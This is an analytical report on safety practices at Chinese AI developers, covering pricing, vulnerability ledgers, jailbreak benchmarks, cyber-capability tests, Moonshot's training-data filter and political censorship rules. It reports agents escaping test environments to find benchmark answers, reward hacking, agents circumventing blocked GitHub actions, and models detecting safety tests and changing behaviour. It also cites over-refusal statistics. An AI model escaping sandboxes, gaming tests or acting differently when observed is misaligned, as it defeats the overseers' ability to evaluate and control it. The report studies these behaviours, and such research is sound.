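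Later evidence suggests that the precautions did not cover the model's behaviour as an agent. Colville reports that in September researchers at Alibaba compared models from four developers, including Alibaba, and found GLM-5.3 the most likely to try to leave its test environment in search of answers. They did not measure whether the attempts succeeded. The finding calls for some caution because Alibaba competes with Zhipu, though its researchers admitted that their own model made such attempts too.

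### The vulnerability list

For a few weeks Zhipu was unusually open about what its models could do. It reported 2,436 vulnerabilities its models had found in 269 software projects. Of these, 1,097 were of medium or high severity, and the oldest was more than 20 years old. Zhipu tracked each one from discovery to repair in a public ledger. The ledger described only flaws the software's makers had already disclosed and fixed. For each of the others, Zhipu published a hash, a short code computed from the text of the finding. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but it lets Zhipu prove later that it had already written the finding down.

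Zhipu counts the discoveries from the launch of GLM-5.2 on 16 June to the end of the reporting period on 30 June, which would mean more than 170 a day. Either the models worked extraordinarily fast or the company was careless in stating the period.

At the end of August Zhipu was still telling shareholders that it updated the ledger continuously. By the autumn it had taken the ledger down in favour of state databases. Colville concludes that such disclosures last only as long as the government allows, since it has rules on how companies may reveal vulnerabilities. He cites no order to take this one down, however. Low prices can't explain the withdrawal, because Zhipu's API prices had doubled by then and a web page costs almost nothing to keep. The withdrawal also went against Zhipu's stated commercial interest, since the company expected customers to trust the model more when outsiders could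 confirm its results.

The ledger was a limited safety disclosure. It helped the makers of the affected software and advertised the model's skill, but it did not show how often GLM-5.3 would help a criminal find the same flaws.

### What MiniMax leaves out

MiniMax has published much less about safety, so outsiders have little evidence to test explanations of its conduct. The Future of Life Institute did not grade it. In blog posts on its M2 and M3 models, the company openly described reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. The examples came from mathematical proofs and the training of realistic chatbots. MiniMax did not say whether its agents had tried to escape their test environments, as several rivals have admitted theirs did. Colville calls it the most opaque of the companies about such incidents.

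The lack of disclosure could mean that nothing happened or that nobody looked. MiniMax's disclosures, like DeepSeek's, cover the kind of cheating that makes the company's own product worse.

MiniMax's silence about safety is more surprising because most of its revenue comes from outside mainland China. The share was about 73 percent in 2025, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026), and still 61 percent in the first half of 2026. If foreign buyers were demanding evidence of safety, MiniMax would be among the first Chinese developers to notice, and could be expected to tell investors about its tests. In 2025 many of those buyers were people making videos or using apps, who are unlikely to ask for a biosecurity test. Developers and business customers, who could ask for more evidence, now provide 63 percent of revenue, up from 30 percent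 a year earlier. So far they have not given MiniMax enough reason to mention safety to shareholders.

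## Alibaba and ByteDance, which can afford to lose money on models

Zhipu and MiniMax depended on investors to pay for their research. Alibaba and ByteDance can draw on profits from shopping, advertising and cloud services, so low earnings on tokens don't have to limit their safety spending. If thin margins were the main cause of weak safeguards, these two companies should have better safeguards than the start-ups. Alibaba partly fits this prediction. Its models give fewer unsafe answers than those of several Chinese rivals, but it failed the risk-assessment part of the AI Safety Index, as did Z.ai and DeepSeek.

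### Alibaba's profits and spending

| Alibaba, billion yuan | July to September 2025 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit | 5.4 | 29.1 |
| Net profit without investment gains and other items | 10.4 | 19.9 |
| Capital spending | about 32 | 50.5 |
| Free cash flow | −21.8 | −34.5 |

(Growth rates give the 2025 figures for operating profit and capital spending.)

Shopping earned most of Alibaba's profit in 2026. The e-commerce group made an adjusted profit of 38.9 billion yuan in the quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Premarket After Q2 Earnings*. The cloud business added nearly 9 billion, a 14.5 percent margin on revenue of 61 billion. But Alibaba's total adjusted profit was 32.6 billion, so the remaining units and central costs together lost about 15 billion yuan in three months. Those units include Alibaba's AI apps, although the accounts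 don't show how much of the loss came from them. These figures also draw on Alibaba Group (2026) and The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*.

Alibaba's profit was low in 2025 largely because it was losing heavily on fast deliveries of food and other goods. Token prices had little to do with it. Most of the recovery in e-commerce profit came from smaller losses on those deliveries.

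A $25 million-a-year testing programme would be a small expense for Alibaba, which spent that much on data centres and other long-term assets about every seven hours in the 2026 quarter. Investors put some pressure on Alibaba because it spends more cash than it takes in. It launched a $10 billion sale of new shares in August to pay for computing, and its share price fell by about 40 percent during 2026. The testing programme would hardly affect the cash shortfall or the share price.

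Despite low model prices, Alibaba is also spending faster than analysts expected, and its cloud margin has risen sooner than forecast. Reuters' *China's slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*, a 2025 commentary, cited a Morningstar estimate of about $71 billion in capital spending over three years, or 15 percent of revenue. In the 2026 quarter, Alibaba's capital spending was almost 19 percent of revenue, a rate of about $30 billion a year. The commentary argued that price wars and slow adoption of AI would hold down profits and therefore investment, and cited a forecast that Alibaba's cloud margin would reach only 9.2 percent in 2027. The company had already passed that level by September 2026.

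### How the models support other sales

Alibaba's AI-related products brought in 17.9 billion yuan in the quarter, equal to 29 percent of cloud revenue. The models also bring people to its shops. In February 2026 Alibaba said it would spend 3 billion yuan on coupons for users of its Qwen chatbot, who could order food and drink inside the app. Daily users rose from 7 million to 58 million, according to The Straits Times' *China’s ByteDance releases Doubao 2.0 AI model for ‘agent era’*. Alibaba's spending works out to about 59 yuan for each additional daily user, though many of the new users may have left once the coupons ran out. The 3 billion yuan would have paid for about 17 years of testing on the American scale.

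Semafor reports that Alibaba is also building its models into workplace software. A scandal over its models could therefore hurt sales of cloud services, office tools and meals. This gives Alibaba a commercial reason to prevent embarrassing answers, but a weaker one to test for biological risks.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is private and doesn't publish comparable accounts. Its Doubao app had 155 million weekly users at the end of 2025, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek's. ByteDance said the top version of Doubao 2.0, released in February 2026, matched GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro while cutting the cost of use roughly tenfold. The company presented its low prices as the result of efficient technology, but outsiders can't check whether those prices cover its costs. This matters less for the price-war explanation than it would at a start-up, because ByteDance could cover a loss on Doubao with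 advertising income.

If Doubao 2.0 really matched those models, ByteDance also can't claim that it was too weak to need dangerous-capability tests.

### Qwen3Guard, a free filter

Alibaba's Qwen team has shown that it can build safety filters. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models that screen users' prompts and another model's answers. They come in three sizes, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, and cover 119 languages and dialects. One version judges a complete text, and the other checks each token as the model writes it, so that a service can stop a harmful answer partway through. The licence lets anyone, including Alibaba's competitors, use and alter the filters for free.

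Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, unsafe or "controversial", which means that one application might allow it and another forbid it. Its categories are violence (including weapons), non-violent crime such as hacking, sexual content, personal data, self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, copyright violations and jailbreaks, which it checks for only in users' prompts. The controversial label suits a cloud company whose customers range from banks to entertainment apps, so customer demand may have influenced the design. The report also gives a technical reason, which is that existing safety tests disagree about borderline cases.

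The team trained the version that judges complete texts on more than 1.19 million examples, some labelled by people and others written by models. Many came in pairs with similar wording, such as a request to make a bomb and a request to make a cake, so that the filter wouldn't learn to treat the word "make" as a warning sign. To find controversial cases, the team split the examples in half and trained a strict and a lenient filter on each half. It then ran each pair of filters on the half they hadn't been trained on and labelled a text controversial when the two disagreed.

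On seven English tests of users' prompts, the largest version of Qwen3Guard had an average F1 score of 90.0, against 87.0 for the best rival, PolyGuard. F1 is a measure out of 100 that falls when a filter misses harmful text or flags harmless text. But for each test, the team treated controversial text as either safe or unsafe, depending on which gave the higher score. A customer has to choose a setting without knowing the right answers, and with either setting fixed, the average is about 86, slightly below PolyGuard's. On tests of models' answers, Qwen3Guard leads with both settings.

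The team also used the Qwen3Guard filter to make a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, safer. It had the model answer harmful requests and jailbreaks, and rewarded it based on how Qwen3Guard rated both its reasoning and its answers. Rewarding safety alone produced a model that refused nearly everything, so the team tried a second reward that also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals.

| Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on, percent | Safe, judged by the WildGuard filter | Safe, judged by a larger Qwen model | Requests refused | Difficult science questions answered correctly |
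|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 59.0 | 43.8 | 6.5 | 55.9 |
| Rewarded for safety alone | 100 | 99.7 | 95.2 | 53.1 |
| Rewarded for safety and helpfulness | 97.4 | 83.4 | 6.2 | 51.2 |

The second method worked well on these tests with only about 20,000 training examples. The model's score fell by almost 5 points on science questions and about 1 point on programming. This result is useful to other developers because DeepSeek had limited a similar kind of training to protect R1's programming ability. However, the team took its test prompts from the same collection as its training prompts, so the model may do worse against new kinds of jailbreak. The two judges' safety scores for the final model also differed by 14 points.

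### Whether Alibaba uses its own tools

An experiment on a small model isn't evidence that Alibaba trains its flagships the same way. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with two layers of safety work, one by the Qwen team on the model and one by Alibaba's security team. It also found that Alibaba's models did better on safety benchmarks than expected. But it found no published safety framework, though Alibaba could afford to write one far more easily than Zhipu could.

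Alibaba's research on agents is similarly strong and just as hard to connect with its products. *The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper from the Qwen team on reward hacking by coding agents, argues that any fixed way of checking an agent eventually fails, because a more capable agent finds new ways to exploit it. Developers therefore have to keep improving the check along with the agent. When the team blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, agents tried other commands to get around the block, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the AI safety non-profit MIRI.

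This work shows that Alibaba has people who understand how agents get around controls, but not that the company would delay a release because of what they found. Like DeepSeek and MiniMax, Alibaba needs such research to make its products work.

### Four models in the same market

The best evidence about how Alibaba's models behave comes from a Chinese-language benchmark. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave four Chinese models the same 9,415 requests. They wrote 538 plain requests about harmful subjects and produced the other 8,877 by disguising these in 21 ways, for instance by giving the model a fictional role or scattering the harmful words through a puzzle. They ran the models on their own servers, without outside filters and with reasoning switched off. Other AI models labelled the answers, and three safety experts checked a sample, concentrating on answers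 the labelling models disagreed about.

| Unsafe answers, percent | Plain requests | Disguised requests | All requests | Unsafe answers with practical detail, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | 0.9 | 11.7 | 11.1 | 4.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1.1 | 13.7 | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 24.9 | 23.6 | 13.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 (Moonshot) | 1.9 | 30.1 | 28.4 | 18.6 |

The last column matters most for serious misuse. The third column mixes trivial failures with dangerous ones, because the benchmark's definition of "unsafe" includes even translating a sentence that praises smoking. This broad definition makes the gap between Kimi and Qwen look smaller. Kimi gave unsafe answers 2.6 times as often as Qwen, but unsafe answers with practical detail 4.4 times as often.

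All four companies sell in the same market under the same national rules, so if prices alone determined safeguards, their results should be close together. Qwen's first place fits the idea that a rich parent company helps, but MiniMax came close behind despite thin margins and large losses. DeepSeek, which is backed by a hedge fund and reports a comfortable margin, gave almost twice as many unsafe answers as MiniMax. Differences between the companies, such as their managers' priorities or training methods, must explain much of the spread.

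The price war could still have weakened safeguards at all four companies, with other causes producing the differences between them. The benchmark can't be used to test this because it includes no model from outside China and none from before May 2024. Four models are also too few to show how a developer's wealth relates to the safety of its models. Most of the researchers work for iFlytek or a related company. iFlytek competes with all four developers and left its own model out of the comparison, but it had no obvious reason to favour Alibaba over DeepSeek.

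Yang and colleagues also tested Qwen3Guard on the models' answers to the disguised requests. It caught 45 percent of the unsafe answers when its "controversial" verdicts counted as safe, and 60 percent when they counted as unsafe. The second setting also flagged 15 percent of the safe answers. The best of the seven filters they tested caught 64 percent of the unsafe answers. The know-how explanation is therefore partly right, since even developers who make a serious attempt don't yet have a reliable filter.

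An imperfect filter could still help a great deal. If DeepSeek and Moonshot ran Qwen3Guard at the stricter setting and it caught 60 percent of each model's unsafe answers, the share of disguised requests that received an unsafe answer would fall from 25 to about 10 percent at DeepSeek and from 30 to about 12 percent at Moonshot. The researchers tested the models without any company filters, so both companies may already have filters that work as well. But all four models came out after Alibaba had published Qwen3Guard, so every developer had access to a competent filter.

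Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, found a similar difference between Alibaba and DeepSeek in June 2026. Qwen3.6-Max resisted a well-known, three-year-old jailbreak that worked on DeepSeek's V4-Pro, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 also resisted it, although the previous Kimi had the worst result in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues. Moonshot may have improved its model, or resistance to one old jailbreak may not predict resistance to others. DeepSeek's failure is still significant because the company had three years to prepare for this prompt.

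Neo Research also measured how often models recognised a safety test and changed their behaviour. Kimi K2.6 did so in 60 percent of cases, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 in 39 percent and V4-Pro in 17 percent. The press account gives no figure for Qwen, so some of Qwen's good results could come from recognising tests. American models have the same problem, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus changed its behaviour in nearly 80 percent of cases. Clement Neo, a founder of the laboratory, said Western companies had invested heavily in research on such risks while Chinese companies had concentrated on capability, but the account doesn't mention prices.

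### ByteDance and the delay of Doubao 2.2

Outsiders know less about the safety of ByteDance's models than about Alibaba's. The Future of Life Institute did not grade ByteDance, and Yang and colleagues did not test Doubao. SemiAnalysis did include ByteDance, and found that neither it nor any other major Chinese developer had published a full set of dangerous-capability tests for a leading text model, even though ByteDance has other sources of income.

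ByteDance postponed Doubao 2.2, which it had planned to release in August 2026, according to 钛媒体's *独家｜字节豆包2.2推迟发布，Coding疯狂补课*. Several people close to the company said it wanted more training time to improve the model's programming, use of software tools and work as an agent. They didn't mention safety, but they weren't speaking for ByteDance and the article was about programming, so safety tests could also have been part of the plan.

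Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba and Tencent all released new models in the two months before ByteDance delayed Doubao 2.2. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, had told staff in July that the company would not improve its models through distillation, which means training on another model's output, even if that left it temporarily behind its rivals. In August the chief executive, Liang Rubo, had told staff that ByteDance would accept a short-term lag for the sake of long-term results, as IT之家's *消息称字节跳动豆包大模型2.2将推迟发布，原计划8月推出* (2026) reports.

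ByteDance can delay a release to improve a model's programming skills, so it can also delay one to run a biology test. Its large audience and other income make a late release less damaging than it would be for a start-up, so lack of time is a poor excuse. Competition still affected how ByteDance used the extra time. It wanted its models to have the kind of impact on programming that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had, and on 20 August it reorganised the department that builds them. The four new divisions handle training data, reinforcement learning, office products and consumer chat. None has safety in its name, though a safety team could work inside one of them or elsewhere in the company.

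## Moonshot, which raised its prices and then filtered its training data

Kimi K3, one of the models that ByteDance wanted to match in programming, was made by Moonshot, a Beijing start-up backed by Alibaba. Moonshot charged six times as much for K3's output as it had for a model released a year earlier. British and American government testers found that K3 would attempt cyberattacks. If thin margins were keeping safeguards weak, K3 should have been safer than the cheap models before it. Three months later, Moonshot took a more serious precaution with a model it sold for a third less.

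### Prices from K2 to K3.1 Pro

| Model | Released | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | $0.60 | $2.50 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | $3 | $15 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | $2 | $10 |

K2's prices come from TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*, K3's from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), and K3.1 Pro's from Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026).

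David Nicholson, an American analyst at the Futurum Group, compared K2's low price to dumping, which means selling abroad below cost. He offered no evidence that Moonshot was selling at a loss, and told TechTarget that the actual cost was the big question. Moonshot published K2's weights on 11 July 2025. A day later, OpenAI postponed its own open model indefinitely to run more safety tests.

With K3, Moonshot stopped competing to be the cheapest. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, spent an average of $0.94 per task on K3, compared with $0.32 on Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $0.04 on DeepSeek's V4-Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost only slightly more than K3, at $1.04.

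Moonshot may not have kept much more of each sale after raising its prices, because its models also became more expensive to run. K2 used 32 billion parameters for each token. K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion, or 3.25 times as many, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Its input price is 3.3 times K2's and its output price is 4 times K2's, so by October prices had risen only a little more than the computing needed for each token. K3's original prices, at 5 and 6 times K2's, probably left more room for profit. Moonshot isn't publicly listed, so it has no published accounts like Zhipu's to check this against.

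Moonshot also protects its income through the licence for K3.1 Pro. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. This makes it harder for a large host to undercut Moonshot. Moonshot could also use these agreements to require hosts to run a filter, although nothing suggests that it does.

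### What testers found in K3

Moonshot's announcement of K3 gives scores on more than 30 benchmarks, none of which measures safety. It does warn that K3 may make unexpected decisions when an instruction is unclear, and advises customers to set firmer limits in their instructions. The warning was justified. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August, K3 got out of a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

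The most detailed outside evidence is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the launch. The two government institutes used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). K3 never gained full control of its target, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

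The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the scores don't show which country's models refuse more.

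Moonshot still published K3's weights and a technical report (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026). The institutes had ranked GLM-5.2 as the best open-weight model for hacking as of June, and K3 beat it on both tests. The release therefore gave attackers a more capable model than any they could have downloaded before, though Moonshot could argue that they already had access to better closed models.

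An earlier model, Kimi-K2.5, had also been weak at refusing harmful requests and gave more unsafe answers than three Chinese rivals in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. Moonshot charged its highest price for a model whose safeguards were still poor.

### How Moonshot filtered the data

K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task, in which the model attempts a task and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Mid-training comes before this stage, when a developer trains the model on more text and code, selected more carefully than the original training data.

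Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as this later training grew. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports the company's explanation that security material was mixed into the general mid-training data and that the reinforcement learning exercises included security tasks. Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, which is hard to accept in full, because somebody at Moonshot included exercises that reward the model for finding vulnerabilities.

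For the open release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks. This suits an open model better than refusal training does, because users can strip out refusals more easily than they can teach the model a skill it never learned. Anyone with enough computing power could still train the model on security material. Few individuals have that much, since the model's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, which is far more than a home computer can handle.

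The filter also probably couldn't erase the hacking knowledge already in K3, the model on which Moonshot built K3.1 Pro. Removing material from the later stages of training could only stop the new model from learning more.

### What a difference of 9.5 points means

Moonshot measured the effect on its own benchmark, xdev-bench-hard. The model receives a program's source code, its compiled version and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It has three attempts to write an attack that lets it run any code on the target. The targets have their normal defences switched on and include the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers use.

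| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's benchmark |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the filter | 90.5 percent |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7 percent |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 percent |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1 percent |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 percent |

The additional training raised the score by 47.7 points over K3. It would have raised it by 57.2 points without the filter, so the filter prevented about a sixth of the gain. Writing an exploit is largely programming, so a model that gets much better at reading code, using tools and correcting its mistakes will also get better at attacking software. The hint and the source code may also make specialised knowledge less important in this test than in a real attack.

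Even the 9.5-point difference is uncertain. All five scores are exact multiples of one twenty-first, which suggests a benchmark of 21 tasks. If so, the unfiltered model solved 19 and the released model solved 17, and a difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance. The scores would also fit a benchmark of 42 or 63 tasks, which would make the comparison somewhat more reliable. The improvement over K3, from 7 tasks to 17, is too large to dismiss as chance even if there were only 21 tasks.

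The scoring may also hide part of the filter's effect. A model gets full credit whether it succeeds on the first attempt or the third, so filtering may have made the model less reliable without lowering its score much. This would matter little to an attacker who can keep trying, but it could matter to one who has to avoid detection.

The Indian Express noted that nobody outside Moonshot had verified the figures when the company announced them. Now that the weights have been released, outsiders can test the filtered model thoroughly, but they would also need the unfiltered version to check the comparison. Neither IT之家 nor Metro Libre mentions a technical report or a new government test in its account of the release on 4 November (5 November in Beijing). IT之家 does report that K3.1 Pro came first among open models in a ranking based on more than 17,500 sessions with real users, but that ranking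 measures usefulness.

### Moonshot's standard for release

Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It also says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The other test scores it published are consistent with that aim.

| Percent | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 42.4 |
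| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0 | 30.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 15.0 |

The second claim is harder to judge. K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 percent on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent in July, three months before K3.1 Pro's release. The 1.5-point gap is too small to rely on because the two sets of tests may have used different settings.

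The standard is also lenient, because it treats closed and open models as equally available to criminals. A stricter standard would compare K3.1 Pro with other models that anyone can download, and the evidence on that comparison conflicts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored higher on Moonshot's benchmark, perhaps by a single task. But on Artificial Analysis's independent Cyber Index, K3.1 Pro scored 64 percent and the DeepSeek model 57 percent, according to Franzen. If the independent index is right, Moonshot again gave attackers a better open model than they already had, even after filtering its training data.

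In its defence, Moonshot says that open models also help people who protect software, especially old systems that rarely get a security review. That benefit is real, but the filter reduces it by making the model less useful to defenders too.

### Why Moonshot changed its approach

Several events in 2026 could have persuaded Moonshot to filter the data.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | AI agents that OpenAI was testing attack Hugging Face, the site where Moonshot publishes its weights |
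| 16 July | Moonshot launches K3 at its highest price |
| 23 July | British and American testers report that K3's safeguards don't stop it from attempting cyberattacks |
| July | The White House accuses Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips |
| August | K3 gets out of a test environment |
| September | Researchers report that Kimi agents explained how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons |
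| Mid-October | China proposes export controls on AI hacking tools |
| 23 October | Moonshot launches K3.1 Pro with filtered training data and lower prices |
| 4 November | Moonshot publishes K3.1 Pro's weights |

The draft export controls are the closest match to the filter in subject. The Indian Express reports that they would ban the export of AI technology that generates or alters malicious software and restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. The draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. If publishing weights counted as an export, a developer would have a strong legal reason to make its open models worse at hacking. But China proposed the rules only about a week before the launch, and they were still open for public comment. Moonshot had to choose its data before it trained the model, so the published draft can't have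 caused the filtering. Officials may have warned developers earlier, though there is no evidence of this.

The September findings are an unlikely cause of the filtering, although they came earlier and Mint reports that Moonshot began a review in response. A few weeks is a short time to filter the data and retrain so large a model. The findings also concerned assassinations and biological weapons, whereas the filter removed material on hacking. A company responding mainly to them would probably have started with biology or with better refusals. The review may have led to other changes that Moonshot hasn't announced.

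The dates don't show which of the events of July and August prompted Moonshot to act. The attack on Hugging Face, the government test and K3's escape all drew attention to what AI agents can do to computer systems, and each left Moonshot enough time to respond. The White House accusation also came early enough and gave Moonshot a reason to look responsible, but it concerned chips. Moonshot's plans to list on a stock exchange developed over a longer period, so their timing doesn't show whether they played a part. A company preparing to sell shares would want to avoid being blamed for a large cyberattack, whatever it charged for tokens.

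The price rise also came early enough to have paid for the filter. But K3 had no reported filter of this kind when Moonshot was charging the most, and Moonshot introduced the filter together with a price cut. Defenders of the price-war explanation could reply that three months of higher income made the work possible. That reply is less convincing because Moonshot was already paying for what it calls "substantially larger" training than K3 had received, and filtering added little expense beyond the effort of finding the material to leave out. Training an unfiltered version for comparison cost more, though Moonshot may already have trained one before it decided on the filter.

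The models' growing ability fits the order of events better. K3 solved a third of the tasks on Moonshot's benchmark, and without the filter its successor would have solved nine tenths of them. Moonshot acted when its own measurements showed a model approaching the best closed ones, much as Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights after finding that the model had become good at hacking. This explanation depends partly on Moonshot's account of its motives, and the public events of the summer may have prompted the measurements.

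### The knowledge was available

The filter suggests that Chinese developers know how to build better safeguards. Moonshot had one of the weaker records on refusals, yet within 14 weeks of launching K3 it had traced a dangerous skill to particular training data, removed the data and measured the result. None of these steps required a new invention. DeepSeek already used automatic filters to remove spam and pornography from its training data, and Alibaba had published a free model that recognises text about hacking.

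Moonshot also seems to have given up little commercially. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test for agents, against 66.4 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Accounts of the announcement include no programming score for the unfiltered version, so the filter may have lowered the model's score slightly without outsiders being able to tell. Moonshot still sold the model as a rival to the best American ones.

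Lack of skill may still explain why the filter achieved so little. Security material is hard to separate from ordinary programming because the same code can show how to fix a flaw or how to exploit it. But Moonshot aimed only to stay behind the closed models, and once K3.1 Pro met that goal, the company had no reason to remove more.

Biology would be a better test of Moonshot's willingness to filter its training data. Programming customers have little use for knowledge of dangerous pathogens, so removing it would do less harm to Moonshot's main business, although some scientific customers might object. On BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark, K3.1 Pro scored 80.6 percent, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 81.9 percent. The benchmark doesn't measure help with weapons, but the score shows that the model is strong in biology. Researchers had reported the biological weapons answers in September, but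 coverage of K3.1 Pro's launch mentions a filter only for hacking.

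## Political filtering and dangerous-capability tests compared

Moonshot filtered hacking material out of its training data, though no rule in force required it to. A Chinese developer that offers a chatbot to the public must by law control what the chatbot says about politics, but no law requires it to test whether the same model could help somebody make a pathogen. The developer pays for political filtering and dangerous-capability tests out of the same income, so if low prices were enough to make safeguards weak, both should be weak.

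### What a developer must do before launch

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued in 2023. The measures require providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that only does research or sells only abroad is exempt.

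A developer whose service could influence public opinion must assess the service's safety and register it before launch. The developer sends its assessment, test questions and list of blocked keywords to the regulator's provincial office, where officials try the model themselves before forwarding the application to Beijing. Registration is now routine, and ChinAI's *Abandoned?* cites a count of 3,739 generative AI tools in China's algorithm registry by 2025.

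The assessment follows a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since November 2025. The standard is formally only recommended, but the regulator uses it to review applications. It developed from a February 2024 technical document that called for developers to prepare three sets of test questions.

| Question set | Minimum size | Pass mark on a sample |
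|---|---|---|
| Questions across 31 kinds of risk | 2,000 | At least 90 percent acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as Chinese history and institutions | 500 | No more than 5 percent refused |

The third set prevents a developer from passing by making its model refuse everything. The questions a model should refuse cover discrimination and breaches of "core socialist values", a category that includes subversion, separatism, terrorism and obscenity.

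The 2024 document also advised providers to watch for models that deceive people or copy themselves, and for the use of AI to write malicious software or make biological and chemical weapons. It set no test questions or pass mark for these risks.

A provider that breaks the rules faces penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws, and the regulator can order it to suspend the service. A suspension would probably hurt a start-up more than a fine, because its users can quickly switch to a rival.

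Generating 3,000 test answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about 40 yuan at DeepSeek's off-peak price for V4-Pro. The staff who write the questions and check the answers cost far more.

### Whether companies comply

Most of the companies in two studies from 2026 seem to comply with the rules, at least when a user makes a request plainly. *ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as assistants for schools. It included 250 requests that a model should refuse. Some concerned matters specific to China, such as state governance, ethnicity and religion, and the rest concerned privacy violations, crime and dangerous instructions, which are harmful anywhere. It also included 100 jailbreaks in which the model had to play a persona.

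| Percent | Plain requests refused | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 99.0 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97.0 | 67.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.7 | 43.0 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro (ByteDance) | 61.1 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.4 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.5 | 100 |

The highest refusal rate, 99.7 percent, came from Safe-InnoSpark, an education model tuned for safety, so it doesn't show what commercial developers do. Three of the four general Chinese models scored near or above the official pass mark of 95 percent, although the test didn't use the regulator's questions.

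The American scores are less alarming than they look because some of the requests were specific to China. An American model that discusses Chinese state governance breaks no rule that applies to its developer. The gap between the two countries' models was 28.9 points wider on the China-specific requests than on the universal ones. The Chinese models still refused more of the universally harmful requests, which is to their credit. DeepSeek's scores are also consistent with FAR.AI's finding that V4-Pro refuses direct requests but complies when jailbroken.

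Doubao's result is harder to explain, because ByteDance answers to the same regulator. Doubao may redirect users where other models refuse outright, and a count of refusals would miss that.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, designed a sharper test of political filtering. They wrote requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. Moonshot's Kimi gave a detailed plan when asked to help organise a petition in a Canadian city, but declined and pointed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese.

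| Requests explicitly refused, percent | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

General caution can't explain a 62-point gap between identical requests. The Chinese models also refused 54 percent of requests to organise people in *support* of a government, compared with 24 percent of requests to express support. This matches a long-standing finding that Chinese censors worry more about people gathering than about people complaining.

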